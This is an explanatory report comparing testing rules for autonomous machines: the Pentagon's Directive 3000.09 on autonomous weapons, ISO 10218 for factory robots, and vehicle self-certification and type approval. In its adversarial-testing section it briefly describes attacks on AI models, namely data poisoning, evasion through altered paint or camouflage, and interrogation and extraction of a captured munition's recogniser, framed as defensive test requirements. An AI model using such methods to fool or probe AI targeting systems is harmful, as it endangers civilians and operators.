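# How testing standards for autonomous machines differ between military and civilian regulators

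## What the three sets of rules are and what testing means in each

An autonomous machine senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions for a time without a person steering it. Loitering munitions, robot arms on assembly lines and driverless taxis are all examples. Their software is often similar too, with cameras or radar feeding a model that identifies objects and a planner that picks the next movement. The rules for testing these machines have much less in common. The US Department of Defense tests its weapons under its own policy, Directive 3000.09. Makers and installers of factory robots work to an international standard, ISO 10218. Road vehicles fall under public law, which works differently in the United States and Europe.

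### The vocabulary of testing

Engineers in all three fields distinguish verification from validation. *Verification* means checking that a system matches its specification. If the specification for a robot arm requires it to halt within half a second of a stop signal, a technician sends the signal many times and measures how long the arm takes to stop. *Validation* means checking that a system does what people need it to do in real conditions of use. Observers watch the same arm on a working factory floor to learn whether half a second is fast enough to avoid hitting someone who stumbles towards it. An arm can pass verification and fail validation if its specification is wrong. Autonomous machines are prone to this because nobody can write down in advance every situation they will meet.

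The military has its own term, *test and evaluation*, for trials and the analysis of their results. Developmental testing happens during design, such as when engineers fly a prototype drone over a range to find its faults. Operational testing has typical users operate the system in realistic conditions, such as when an infantry platoon flies the drone while another unit jams its radio.

*Functional safety* is the part of safety that depends on a control system doing its protective job correctly. A light beam that cuts a robot's power when a hand crosses it is an example, because it protects nobody if the sensor or the circuit fails. A fence around the robot is also a safety measure, but not a functional one. An *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which an automated system is designed to work, such as the mapped streets of one city, below 45 miles per hour, with no snow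 on the ground. A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A taxi company might argue that its cars are safe on those streets because they brake in time for pedestrians, and support the claim about braking with track tests and simulations.

A *learned controller* is software that chooses a machine's actions using a model trained on data, whereas older software follows rules that a programmer wrote by hand. One example is a neural network trained on recordings of human drivers to turn camera images into steering commands. The network is hard to verify because no engineer wrote down what it should do with each image, so there is no detailed specification to check it against.

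### A Pentagon order to itself

Directive 3000.09 is an instruction from the leadership of the Department of Defense to the rest of the department. (Since September 2025 the department has also used the name Department of War, a secondary designation according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).) Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first edition in November 2012. A later deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, approved the January 2023 edition, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive binds the military services, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands and every other unit of the department when they design, buy, test or use weapons with autonomous functions. It does not list contractors, but it affects those that build such weapons because the department cannot field a weapon that does not comply.

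The directive's main category is the *autonomous weapon system*, which, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further action by an operator. A *semi-autonomous weapon system* is intended to attack only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Some autonomous weapons need *senior review*, meaning three senior Pentagon officials must approve them before formal development and again before fielding.

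Whether the strictest rules apply to a weapon depends partly on how the department intends to use it, not just on its hardware. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), published in the legal and security journal Just Security, gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the defence company Anduril. The Altius can carry out a whole mission by itself, but operators reportedly still make the final decision on each engagement, so in practice it is a semi-autonomous weapon.

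The directive sets no penalty for violations, but the department may not develop or field a weapon that needs senior review unless the officials approve it. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. No outside regulator takes part, and the public rarely learns how a review ended. In September 2023, a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the process for any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

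Congress is the main outside check, and so far it has mostly asked for information. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department must notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days, report to them every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and notify Congress of any waiver.

An internal order is also easy to rewrite. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which gave the department 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive had never before had a fixed revision cycle. Below, "the directive" means the January 2023 edition.

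According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill on June 10, 2026 that would write the existing review process into law, making it harder to change, and add criteria for verification, validation and testing. The draft would also set up a repository of data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It gives a central role to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon office that oversees realistic trials. In its budget request that year, the Pentagon proposed cutting that office's funds by two thirds.

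*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October 2026 report by a congressional watchdog in which officials acknowledged that AI weapons and projects do not always adhere closely to the department's own AI guidelines. The department writes and enforces these guidelines itself, as it does Directive 3000.09, but the acknowledgment is not evidence that anyone has skipped a weapon review under that directive.

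### A voluntary standard that other law makes weighty

ISO 10218 comes from the International Organization for Standardization, a federation of national standards bodies. Roberta Nelson Shea, the convenor of the responsible working group, is an executive at the robot maker Universal Robots. This is common in standards work because the people who understand the machines best tend to build or sell them. The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) reports that the latest revision took nearly eight years. The White House, by contrast, allowed 90 days for Directive 3000.09.

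Part 1 of the standard is for companies that design and manufacture robots. Part 2 is for integrators, the firms that install a robot in a particular workplace and fit it with tools and safeguards. The division makes sense because the danger depends on the installation. An arm fitted with a blade, for example, is more dangerous than the same arm fitted with a foam pad. The 2025 edition also incorporates ISO/TS 15066, formerly a separate document on robots that share a workspace with people, which includes limits on how hard a robot may press or strike a person. National bodies adopt the text under their own names. The previous edition became ANSI R15.06 in the United States and CSA Z434 in Canada, according to The Robot Report.

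ISO 10218 is a voluntary standard. The organisation that publishes it has no inspectors and cannot fine anyone, but other rules, such as workplace law, can give it force. In the United States, employers have a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm. An inspector who finds an unguarded robot can cite the standard as evidence that the industry recognises the hazard.

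European machinery law requires manufacturers to meet broad safety requirements before they sell a machine in the European Union. If a manufacturer follows a standard that the European Commission has formally listed for this purpose, the law presumes that it has met the requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer that departs from the standard must show by other means that the machine is safe. Much of the remaining enforcement comes through contracts, since a carmaker ordering a welding line can make compliance a condition of payment.

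A company that ignores ISO 10218 faces no penalty for that alone. But inspectors may cite the company, regulators may ban sales of the machine, customers may refuse delivery, or an injured worker may sue and argue that the standard represents the ordinary level of care.

### Vehicle rules, and two ways of enforcing them

Vehicle rules are law from the start and bind manufacturers directly. The two main systems differ in when a regulator looks at the evidence.

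The United States uses *self-certification*, in which the maker declares that its product meets the rules and the regulator acts afterwards if it does not. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, a federal agency, writes the safety standards. A manufacturer checks for itself that a model complies, labels each car to say so, and starts selling. The agency buys some cars and tests them. It can order a recall if a car fails a standard or has a safety defect that no standard covers, and it can seek fines. The states decide who may drive on their roads, and many have their own rules for driverless cars.

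European countries and many others use *type approval*, in which an authority must approve a design before anyone may sell it. The maker submits documents and sample vehicles to a national authority, which has a technical service run or witness the tests. After approval, the maker must show that the cars leaving the factory match the approved type. Under a 1958 United Nations agreement, participating countries accept one another's approvals for the UN regulations they apply. The European Union uses many of those regulations and adds its own. If an authority withdraws an approval, the maker can no longer lawfully sell the model.

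The choice between the systems may matter little for an ordinary brake, because both rely on a defined test with a pass mark. It matters more for a new function that no rule yet covers, such as a car's ability to drive itself on motorways. Under self-certification, the company has no standard on driving skill to certify against, so it may sell the car as long as the rest of it complies, and the regulator may not examine the evidence closely until after a crash. Under type approval, the company has to wait for a rule or an exemption that allows an authority to approve the system. Self-certification gets new technology onto the road sooner and relies on the threat of recall, while type approval delays the technology but catches some faults earlier. How well type approval works depends on how well the authority understands the system.

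Most robot makers declare that their own products conform to the rules, which is close to self-certification. The Pentagon's senior review resembles type approval in that it comes before use. But the Pentagon officials belong to the organisation that wants the weapon, whereas a vehicle authority does not approve cars for its own use.

### Three harms, one of them with an enemy

The directive's guidelines aim to reduce *unintended engagements*. The Department of Defense defines these as the use of force against people or things that the commander or operator did not mean to target, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. ISO 10218 aims to prevent injury to people who work beside robots. The rules for automated vehicles are mainly meant to prevent crashes on roads where other people may be careless or drunk but are not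 trying to make the car fail.

An opponent who *is* trying changes what a test result is worth. Let $p(c)$ be the share of encounters in which some condition $c$ occurs, and $f(c)$ the chance that the machine fails in that condition. The overall failure rate is then

$$R = \sum_c p(c)\,f(c).$$

In an invented example, a machine fails once in 1,000 encounters in normal conditions and once in two under a particular kind of glare, which occurs in one encounter in 1,000. Overall, it fails about once in 670 encounters. A car company can estimate that rate by driving a great many miles, because the glare will keep occurring about as often as before. An enemy who discovers the weakness can produce the glare every time, so the same machine then fails in one encounter in two.

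For this reason the directive requires trials against adversaries who adapt and use realistic countermeasures, and its definition of "failure" covers jamming, spoofing and decoys as well as coding errors. It also requires testing whether the software can be reprogrammed quickly using new data. Changing a proven safety function in a factory is a risk to control, but a weapon is riskier if its software cannot be changed quickly, because the enemy will keep adapting.

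Civilian rules mostly assume that nobody is trying to make the machine fail, but this difference from military rules is not absolute. People do interfere with civilian machines. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 also includes cybersecurity requirements where cybersecurity affects robot safety, according to The Robot Report.

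The harm a machine could cause also affects what it can safely do when it is uncertain. A robot arm that loses track of a nearby worker can usually stop, at the loss of a few seconds of production. A car can often stop too, though stopping in a fast lane is dangerous. A weapon that holds its fire may leave the people it protects exposed. Under the directive, minimising failures means making unintended engagements acceptably rare, and acceptably limited in their effects, while the weapon still does its job. The department does not have to reduce the risk as far as possible "by never engaging targets". Testers therefore have to measure both how often a weapon strikes the wrong target and how often it fails to strike the right one, and reducing one error tends to increase the other. Car makers face a milder version of this problem, since a car that brakes too readily is useless and risks being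 hit from behind.

Having an enemy is also a reason for secrecy. A public recall notice that describes how a car's sensors fail helps the car's owners, but a similar notice about a missile would help the people it is aimed at. Some of the Pentagon's silence about its reviews may be institutional habit, but part of it has a real reason. The silence prevents outsiders from checking the evidence as they sometimes can for cars.

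| Regime | Author | Legal force | Harm it guards against | Who judges the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | US Department of Defense | Internal order; names no penalty; the deputy secretary can waive senior review | Unintended engagement by a weapon facing an enemy | The department's own testers and, for some weapons, three senior officials |
| ISO 10218 | International Organization for Standardization | Voluntary; gains force through workplace law, machinery law and contracts | Injury to a worker beside a robot | Maker and integrator, sometimes an outside certifier; inspectors and courts afterwards |
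| Vehicle rules, US | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, under acts of Congress; states for road use | Law; recalls and fines | Crash among road users | The maker first, the agency after sale |
| Vehicle rules, UN and EU | Governments in the UN forum; EU institutions | Law; no sale without approval | Crash among road users | A national approval authority and its technical service, before sale |

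## What the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires

Directive 3000.09 requires testing for nearly every US weapon with autonomous functions, and the senior review for a smaller group. For example, a homing missile that a pilot fires at one chosen aircraft must be tested but does not need review by the three officials. The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, mines, unguided munitions, manually guided munitions, or unarmed platforms.

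Section 3 of the directive, which covers testing, applies whichever purchasing route the Pentagon uses, including those built for speed. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves the operational test plans of major programmes and any others the office has taken under its oversight, but a small drone programme may have to run the same tests without anyone outside its own service approving the plan.

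### What the tests have to show

Section 3 of the directive calls for verification and validation of the weapon's hardware and software, including repeated tests of whether it can withstand cyberattacks. It also calls for realistic developmental and operational trials against opponents who adapt. The Department of Defense requires these measures, together with training and doctrine, to give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as its users expect and is robust enough to keep failures rare and limited.

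The weapon must also finish its attacks within the time, area and other limits that the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or get further input from an operator. Suppose a commander sends a munition to attack armoured vehicles on one stretch of road for 20 minutes. Testers could leave the road empty, park an armoured vehicle just beyond the boundary, and watch what the munition does after the 20 minutes are up.

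Testers must also analyse unanticipated emergent behaviour, which arises when parts interact and which tests of single parts miss. For example, each drone in a group might treat a report from another drone as evidence that a vehicle is hostile. The rule looks sensible when two drones fly together, but in a group of 20, one mistaken report could pass from drone to drone and return to its source as apparent confirmation.

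Two clauses deal specifically with AI. One requires trials to confirm that the AI is robust "according to design requirements", so a target recogniser that fails in fog can pass if the requirements never mention fog. The other requires tests of rapid reprogramming. With a neural network, engineers may find it harder to check the new version quickly than to make it.

Testing continues after the first full operational trials. The programme collects data from the weapon, and testers check that later changes have not weakened critical safety features, using automated tools such as simulation where they can. The service that owns the weapon must also monitor whether a change in its design or surroundings requires more tests.

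### Operating states and the transition matrix

The directive uses two terms from control engineering to set how much retesting a change needs. An *operating state* is one or more variables that reflect the system's status. A *state transition matrix* records the system's ability to move from one state to another. For example, a hypothetical loitering munition, a drone that circles until it dives on a target, has four states. In its matrix, a 1 means that it can go directly from the state on the left to the state at the top.

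| From \ to | Search | Track | Attack | Abort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Track | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attack | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Abort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The 0 in the first row is a safety feature because the munition cannot attack anything it has not first tracked, and a supervisor has time to cancel the attack while the munition is tracking.

If the maker adds a state called Reacquire, for a target that drives behind a building, the directive provides for extra trials designed for that state. Testers might check what the munition does when a different vehicle comes out on the far side. The matrix also grows from 16 entries to 25, and someone has to determine which of the nine new entries should be 0.

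A second update might add no state and change only one entry in the matrix, turning the 0 in the first row into a 1 so that the munition can dive at once on a strong match. The supervisor may then lose the chance to cancel. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation may order new operational trials of the whole weapon after changes to the matrix.

The matrix shows which moves between states are possible but not what triggers them. If the maker retrains the target recogniser and the munition then goes from Track to Attack on weaker evidence, every entry in the matrix stays the same. The 2012 edition required testers to look for new states and for changes in the matrix. The 2023 edition requires them to look for new states and "other relevant changes", which is vaguer but should include a retrained recogniser.

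### Two approvals before a weapon reaches the field

The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, take part in both stages of the senior review. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering in the stage before formal development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment in the stage before fielding. A working group supports the review, with staff from the officials' offices, the department's lawyers, the operational testers and others.

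Formal development begins only after engineers have matured the technology and finished a preliminary design. Research before that point needs no approval. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters in January 2023 that the directive does not cover science and technology work, according to the trade publication Breaking Defense. A laboratory can therefore build and fly an experimental autonomous weapon without the review, but it cannot then give the prototype to troops for operational use, because the directive counts that as fielding, whatever the programme is called.

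The officials have seven things to verify on each occasion. The table groups them by subject.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force | Trials have demonstrated that the controls, doctrine and training allow it |
| Limits on attacks | The design keeps attacks within the intended time and area, or the weapon stops or gets operator input | No separate item |
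| People and things that are not targets | The design and the planned way of using it account for the risk to them | No separate item |
| Safety and security | The design minimises the probability and consequences of failures | The protections are in place, and so is a system for monitoring changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist to test under realistic conditions, to a sufficient standard | Tests assess performance under realistic conditions and have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct it |
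| Training and controls | No separate item | Training is adequate, and trained operators can readily understand the controls (two items) |
| AI policy | Plans are in place to follow the department's AI principles | Use of the AI will follow them |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A full legal review is complete |

The officials check the limits on attacks and the risk to bystanders only while the weapon is being designed. At the second review, they rely on test results to show that the design worked. They must verify that testing *assesses* the weapon's performance, but the list sets no minimum level. They may reject a weapon that tested badly, though the list doesn't require them to.

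A new version of an approved weapon must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ "substantially" enough to put it outside the earlier approval. The directive does not define "substantially", so if a weapon's software changes every month, how often it is reviewed depends largely on who decides whether a change is substantial.

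### Four exemptions and a waiver

Paragraph 1.2.d of the directive frees four kinds of weapon from the senior review, though not from the tests.

- Semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously, such as the homing missile above.
- Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases with people on them, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people aboard, against sudden or massed attack. They may select only materiel, which means equipment and not people. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles is the usual example.
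- Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again against materiel only.
- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some kinds of electronic jamming.

"Operator-supervised" means a person can step in and stop the weapon before it does unacceptable damage. But a missile may arrive within seconds, leaving the supervisor little time to do so.

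The 2023 edition added the third exemption and widened the second. In the 2012 edition, which the Department of Defense reissued with administrative changes in 2017, the second exemption covered only the defence of crewed installations and platforms, and the weapon had to be on board the platform it defended. It now also allows networked defence, in which the weapon can be somewhere else.

Another change affects armed drones. Under the 2012 exemption for semi-autonomous weapons, a weapon on an uncrewed platform had to be designed so that it would not start choosing its own targets if it lost contact with its operator. The 2023 exemption replaces that condition with a requirement that the weapon have no mode in which it is *intended* to function autonomously. The two rules would usually exempt the same weapons, but compliance with the 2023 rule is harder to test because it depends on intent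 rather than on what a drone does when testers cut its radio link.

The programme must record its reasons for considering a weapon exempt before formal development and again before fielding. It can ask the working group for advice but does not have to. Combatant commanders, who run operations in the field, need specific approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemption.

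The 2023 edition also made the urgent-need waiver easier to request. The 2012 edition listed the three reviewing officials, joined by "and", as able to request one from the deputy secretary. The 2023 edition lists four officials joined by "or", so any one of them can make the request. The 2023 edition sets no expiry date for the waiver and does not require a review afterwards.

The waiver does not lift the testing rules in Section 3. The 2012 edition explicitly barred waivers of the legal review. That exception is gone, so a waiver can now excuse the three officials from checking that this review is complete. But the military services must still carry out legal reviews of the weapons they acquire or modify, under a separate paragraph that the waiver does not affect.

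Section 1061 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 introduced the duty to notify Congress of waivers, but it does not give members a veto.

### How sure is sure enough

The directive sets no pass mark, and it gives no maximum rate of unintended engagements, minimum number of trials or statistical confidence level. The closest it comes to a rule is that testing should meet a "sufficient standard" consistent with the potential consequences of a mistake. A single number for every weapon would make little sense, because a jammer that disables the wrong drone should not need the same evidence as a munition that could strike a bus. But the department could have set different numbers for different kinds of weapon.

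The directive's definition of failure makes the standard even looser, because it requires only that unintended engagements be acceptably rare while the weapon does its job. The acceptable rate depends partly on how important the mission is. Officials might tolerate an error rate for a ship under missile attack that they would reject for a routine patrol.

The 2012 edition required testing, training and doctrine together to "ensure" that weapons functioned as anticipated, whereas the 2023 edition requires them only to "provide sufficient confidence" that weapons will do so.

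This can easily be read as a retreat, because a requirement that testing ensure a weapon works makes any failure evidence of poor testing. When testing need only provide sufficient confidence, officials can accept a known risk, and they alone decide what is sufficient.

The argument for replacing "ensure" is that no finite number of trials can guarantee how a weapon will behave, especially against an enemy whose behavior is not yet known. On this view, the new wording describes more accurately what tests can achieve.

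That defence is right about testing, but it would be more persuasive if the department had replaced the impossible promise with something measurable. A statement of confidence normally gives both a confidence level and an upper limit on the failure rate. The 2023 edition does make the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", a task that the 2012 edition did not mention. But it lists this work among research priorities, so the thresholds still have to be developed, and weapons do not yet have to meet them.

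The new wording probably has little practical effect. Section 3 still opens by stating that its tests are there "to ensure" that weapons function as anticipated, and the phrase "sufficient standard" was already in the 2012 review.

Other edits to the testing rules may matter more. The 2012 directive required a regression test after any change to a weapon that had been through operational trials, rerunning earlier tests on the new software to see whether anything had broken. It also required integrated testing of each new operating state. Under the 2023 version, much of this happens "as directed by" the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, and the tests need only be "appropriate" or "tailored". Testers can therefore concentrate on the changes that matter, but the rule now depends on one office, whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two thirds.

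The 2023 edition of the directive added several requirements. Attacks must stay within a geographic area as well as a time limit, officials must consider the risk to non-targets, and engineers must show that they can reprogram the weapon quickly. The definition of unintended engagement also changed. The earlier version, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, covered the use of force "resulting in damage" to people or things that operators did not mean to target. The current one covers force used *against* them, so read literally, it includes a shot at the wrong vehicle even if it misses.

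Commentators disagreed less about how much the revision changed than about whether the policy is good enough. The introduction to a line-by-line commentary by Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the original directive, called the revision the first major policy update since 2012. Horowitz called the edits "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" and explained that the department has to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the new text did not radically change the old one, but saw that as the problem because it considered the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks of autonomous weapons.

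Testing can answer only part of that criticism, because a weapon could meet every requirement in Section 3 and critics could still believe nobody should build it. The directive does not address whether such weapons should be built. The Congressional Research Service notes that, contrary to a number of news reports, US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons.

### The order to rewrite it

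In mid-August 2026, three weeks before NSPM-11's deadline for an update, the Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the January 2023 edition with no changes. As of early December, after the deadline had passed, there was no public sign of a replacement. The department may still have met the deadline, since it restricts access to some of its directives and classifies others. But because of the 30-day notice rule, Congress should hear of a new edition even if the public does not.

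Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a November 30 memo about a new headquarters that would bring together the military's scattered drone programmes and begin work by October 2027. The milestones Vincent reports cover a commander, career paths for robotics specialists and the power to buy equipment, but not testing.

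The White House memorandum requires the new edition of the directive to follow a general AI policy. That policy tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to adapt commercial and open-source AI, but it also calls for rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification, and for AI that is reliable, robust and controllable. The memorandum defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions", which is a stricter standard than the current directive's "according to design requirements". If the new edition adopted this definition, testers would have more to do while under pressure from the rest of the policy to finish sooner.

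A week after the memorandum came out, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a hurried rewrite. He asked how the department would limit the damage if a revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or reduced the role of human judgment (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). Gallego was worried about friendly fire and harm to civilians. He was also worried that an enemy could learn how to make a hastily fielded weapon misfire and provoke an accident on an ally's territory, so that the ally would stop letting the United States use its bases and airspace.

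Gallego asked six questions and requested answers by June 26. They included whether the department had assessed the basing risk and whether its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff who analyse civilian harm during development and testing.

CSIS also wants the update to define lethal autonomous weapons to include the software that fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike, as well as the drone or missile that strikes. Under the current text, the testing rules apply to software that points out targets to an operator when it is part of a semi-autonomous weapon. If the same software runs in a command post and sends suggestions to many weapons, it may not be part of any one of them, and the directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems. Gallego's first question, about friendly fire caused by AI targeting recommendations, relates to the same gap.

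An article in Just Security argued that the existing definitions need an update, not an overhaul. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* correctly reported that the directive does not cover specific testing protocols for AI. Section 3 does, however, contain two general clauses on testing AI.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill of June 2026 would write the senior review into law and goes further than the directive on several points. It tries to give some content to the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which has never had a clear definition. According to the Arms Control Association, weapons would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or stop an attack, and have a fail-safe that permits manual control. They would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. Testers can check most of these requirements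 by pressing the stop control during an attack run or reading the log afterwards.

The draft would also make the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for ensuring that weapons work as anticipated against adaptive adversaries, restoring the verb "ensure," which the Pentagon softened in 2023. It would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not for choosing nuclear targets. Most of the language came from a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The draft would bind the department only if Congress passed it into law.

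## How the US military tests autonomous systems in practice

Directive 3000.09 requires realistic tests but leaves their design to other documents. The most specific is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which the military services must follow in operational and live-fire testing of systems that use AI or act autonomously. (Live-fire tests check whether a weapon survives enemy attack and whether it does the damage it should.) The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers the developmental stage but is only advice.

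The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples such as photographs marked "tank" or "truck". It does not yet cover generative AI or reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, usually in simulation. The department plans to add both when test procedures for them mature. The lack of guidance on reinforcement learning is a large gap because engineers often use it to train robot controllers. A weapon with such a controller still has to meet the directive's testing rules, but its operational testers have no AI-specific manual.

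### Planning the tests

If the Army wanted the loitering munition from the previous section to hunt armoured vehicles along a road, the programme would write a master plan for testing. Under the manual, the plan must describe each AI model and its training data, name the measures of performance, and explain how the programme will monitor the fielded weapon for changes that call for new tests.

Precision and recall are two of the required measures. Suppose the target recogniser is tested on 1,000 vehicles, 100 of them armoured. It flags 90 vehicles as armoured, and 81 of those are. Its precision, the share of flagged vehicles that are armoured, is 81/90, or 90%. Its recall, the share of armoured vehicles it flagged, is 81/100, or 81%.

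The recogniser raised nine false alarms on 900 harmless vehicles, a rate of 1%. On a road where only 10 vehicles in 1,000 are armoured, it would flag about eight armoured vehicles and ten harmless ones, and its precision would fall to 45% with no change to the software. The mix of vehicles in the test data therefore matters as much as the choice of measure, and the manual requires test data that represent real operations.

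It also keeps some of those data away from the people who built the model. The developers train the model on one dataset, tune it on a second, and check the finished version on a third, which they share with the testers. The testers reserve a fourth set that the developers never see. It shares no examples with the other three and must include conditions missing from the training data. If the developers trained the recogniser on desert photographs, the testers might add snow, camouflage nets, and a civilian lorry carrying a wrecked tank.

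Testers also need the developers' training data and the model itself, which a company may regard as trade secrets. Under the manual, testers therefore work with the programme manager on the contract, because a company has little reason to hand over more once it has been paid.

### From simulation to live flights

No programme can fly every combination of conditions. Testing the munition against four vehicle types, in three kinds of weather, by day and night, at three distances and with four countermeasures would take 288 flights to cover each combination once. Combinatorial testing, a technique named in the manual, covers interactions between conditions with far fewer flights. Sixteen well-chosen flights would include every pair of settings at least once, such as night with a decoy, or fog with a long distance. They could still miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine,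 and one flight per pair is far too few to estimate a failure rate.

The guidebook recommends that testers first run the recogniser alone on huge batches of images, because those runs cost little. Testers learn where it nearly always succeeds, where it nearly always fails, and where the outcome is in doubt, and they carry the doubtful conditions forward to more realistic tests. They then run a simulation on the type of processor used in the munition to check whether the recogniser decides in time. Next, operators take part using simulators. The real munition then flies against simulated targets, and later against real ones on a closed range. In the operational test, soldiers use it in a realistic exercise.

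When a live flight's results differ from the simulation's, the cause is usually a flaw in the simulation, according to the guidebook. If real dust hides vehicles at half the simulated distance, engineers correct the dust model and rerun the simulated tests that relied on it.

The method is weakest when testers discard the "easy" conditions. If the simulation wrongly rates a condition as easy, they may never fly in it, so no live flight will expose the mistake. A few flights in supposedly easy conditions would guard against this, though they look wasteful under the guidebook's reasoning that a test with a predictable result produces little useful evidence.

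### Attacking the machine and recording its reasons

Adversarial testing means deliberately searching for failures. In simulation, a program might vary the paint, the sun's angle and the camouflage on a bus until it finds the smallest change that makes the recogniser classify the bus as a tank. Testers could then paint a real bus that way and fly the munition over it.

The manual requires live-fire testing to include four kinds of attack on AI. Poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from, and evasion fools the trained model with misleading input. Interrogation is querying a system to learn how it responds, and extraction is pulling information out of it. An enemy who recovers an unexploded munition could do the last two by showing its camera thousands of pictures and noting which ones it treats as targets.

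When the munition does attack the wrong thing, testers need to know why. *Cognitive instrumentation* is equipment and software inside the machine that records what it sensed, how it interpreted the scene, and how it reached a decision. If the munition dives on a burnt-out lorry, the log might show that the camera worked and the recogniser gave only a 55% chance that the lorry was a tank, but the planner was set to attack at 50% or above. Raising that threshold may then be a better fix than retraining the recogniser.

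The log would not show why the recogniser gave 55%, but it would narrow down where to look. The guidebook acknowledges that instrumentation costs money, produces large amounts of data, and may still leave AI components hard to understand.

Testers also record the soldiers' performance. Under the manual, they evaluate whether users can predict what the system will do and notice unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm. In our example, testers could make the munition track the wrong vehicle and time the supervisor's response. If the munition allows six seconds to cancel and most soldiers need nine, supervision would usually fail to stop the attack.

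### What the evaluator writes, and what happens afterwards

The evaluator judges whether the weapon is effective, suitable, survivable and lethal. Effective means typical users can accomplish the mission with it, and suitable means they can keep it working and use it safely in the field. The manual calls for evidence and reasoning about performance across the whole range of conditions, so a single overall score is not enough. A useful report on our munition might conclude that it is effective by day against uncovered vehicles but ineffective against vehicles under nets, and that there is too little evidence to judge it in snow. The report would also identify the software version, because the findings may not hold for the next one.

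With *continuous testing*, the programme tests each new version without waiting for the next big trial. Each night, for example, a computer could replay every recorded flight through the latest recogniser. If the new version finds more tanks under nets but starts flagging buses, the engineers hold it back. The programme also monitors weapons in the field for *data drift*, which occurs when the scenes they encounter become less like the data used to train and test them.

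According to the guidebook, contracts may not provide for continuous testing, and current policy does not always support it. In December 2025, after an audit, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, made 13 recommendations for involving testers earlier and testing in shorter cycles. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

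*Task-based certification* approves a machine for particular tasks, much as a pilot qualifies for daytime flying before night flying. The Army might certify a munition to search and track anywhere but to attack only in open country. If an update changes only the tracking software, testers can concentrate on the tasks that depend on tracking. However, a machine that does each task well can still fail when switching between them.

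### Rating a hazard

Analysts have to identify hazards before they can rate them, and one method in the guidebook for doing this is System-Theoretic Process Analysis. Analysts list the losses they want to avoid and draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. For every command, they ask what would happen if it were missing, given when it should not be, badly timed, or too long or short. Then they work out what could cause each dangerous case.

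The guidebook describes a 2023 case study by Bowers and Thomas in which a team applied the method to an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network. The aircraft had already been through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes. The team found 50 safety-critical issues that those processes had missed, which led to 49 changes to the flight-test procedures. Some handovers between the human and the software were ambiguous, and the manoeuvre meant to return control safely to the human might itself have been unsafe. The study had no comparison team, and results depend heavily on the analysts' skill, so the count doesn't predict how many issues the method would find elsewhere.

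Military Standard 882E, the Pentagon's system-safety standard, dates from 2012 and rates each hazard by how severe the worst credible accident would be and how likely it is. "Catastrophic" includes any accident that could kill someone. "Critical" includes permanent partial disability, "marginal" includes an injury that causes someone to miss at least one day of work, and "negligible" covers anything less.

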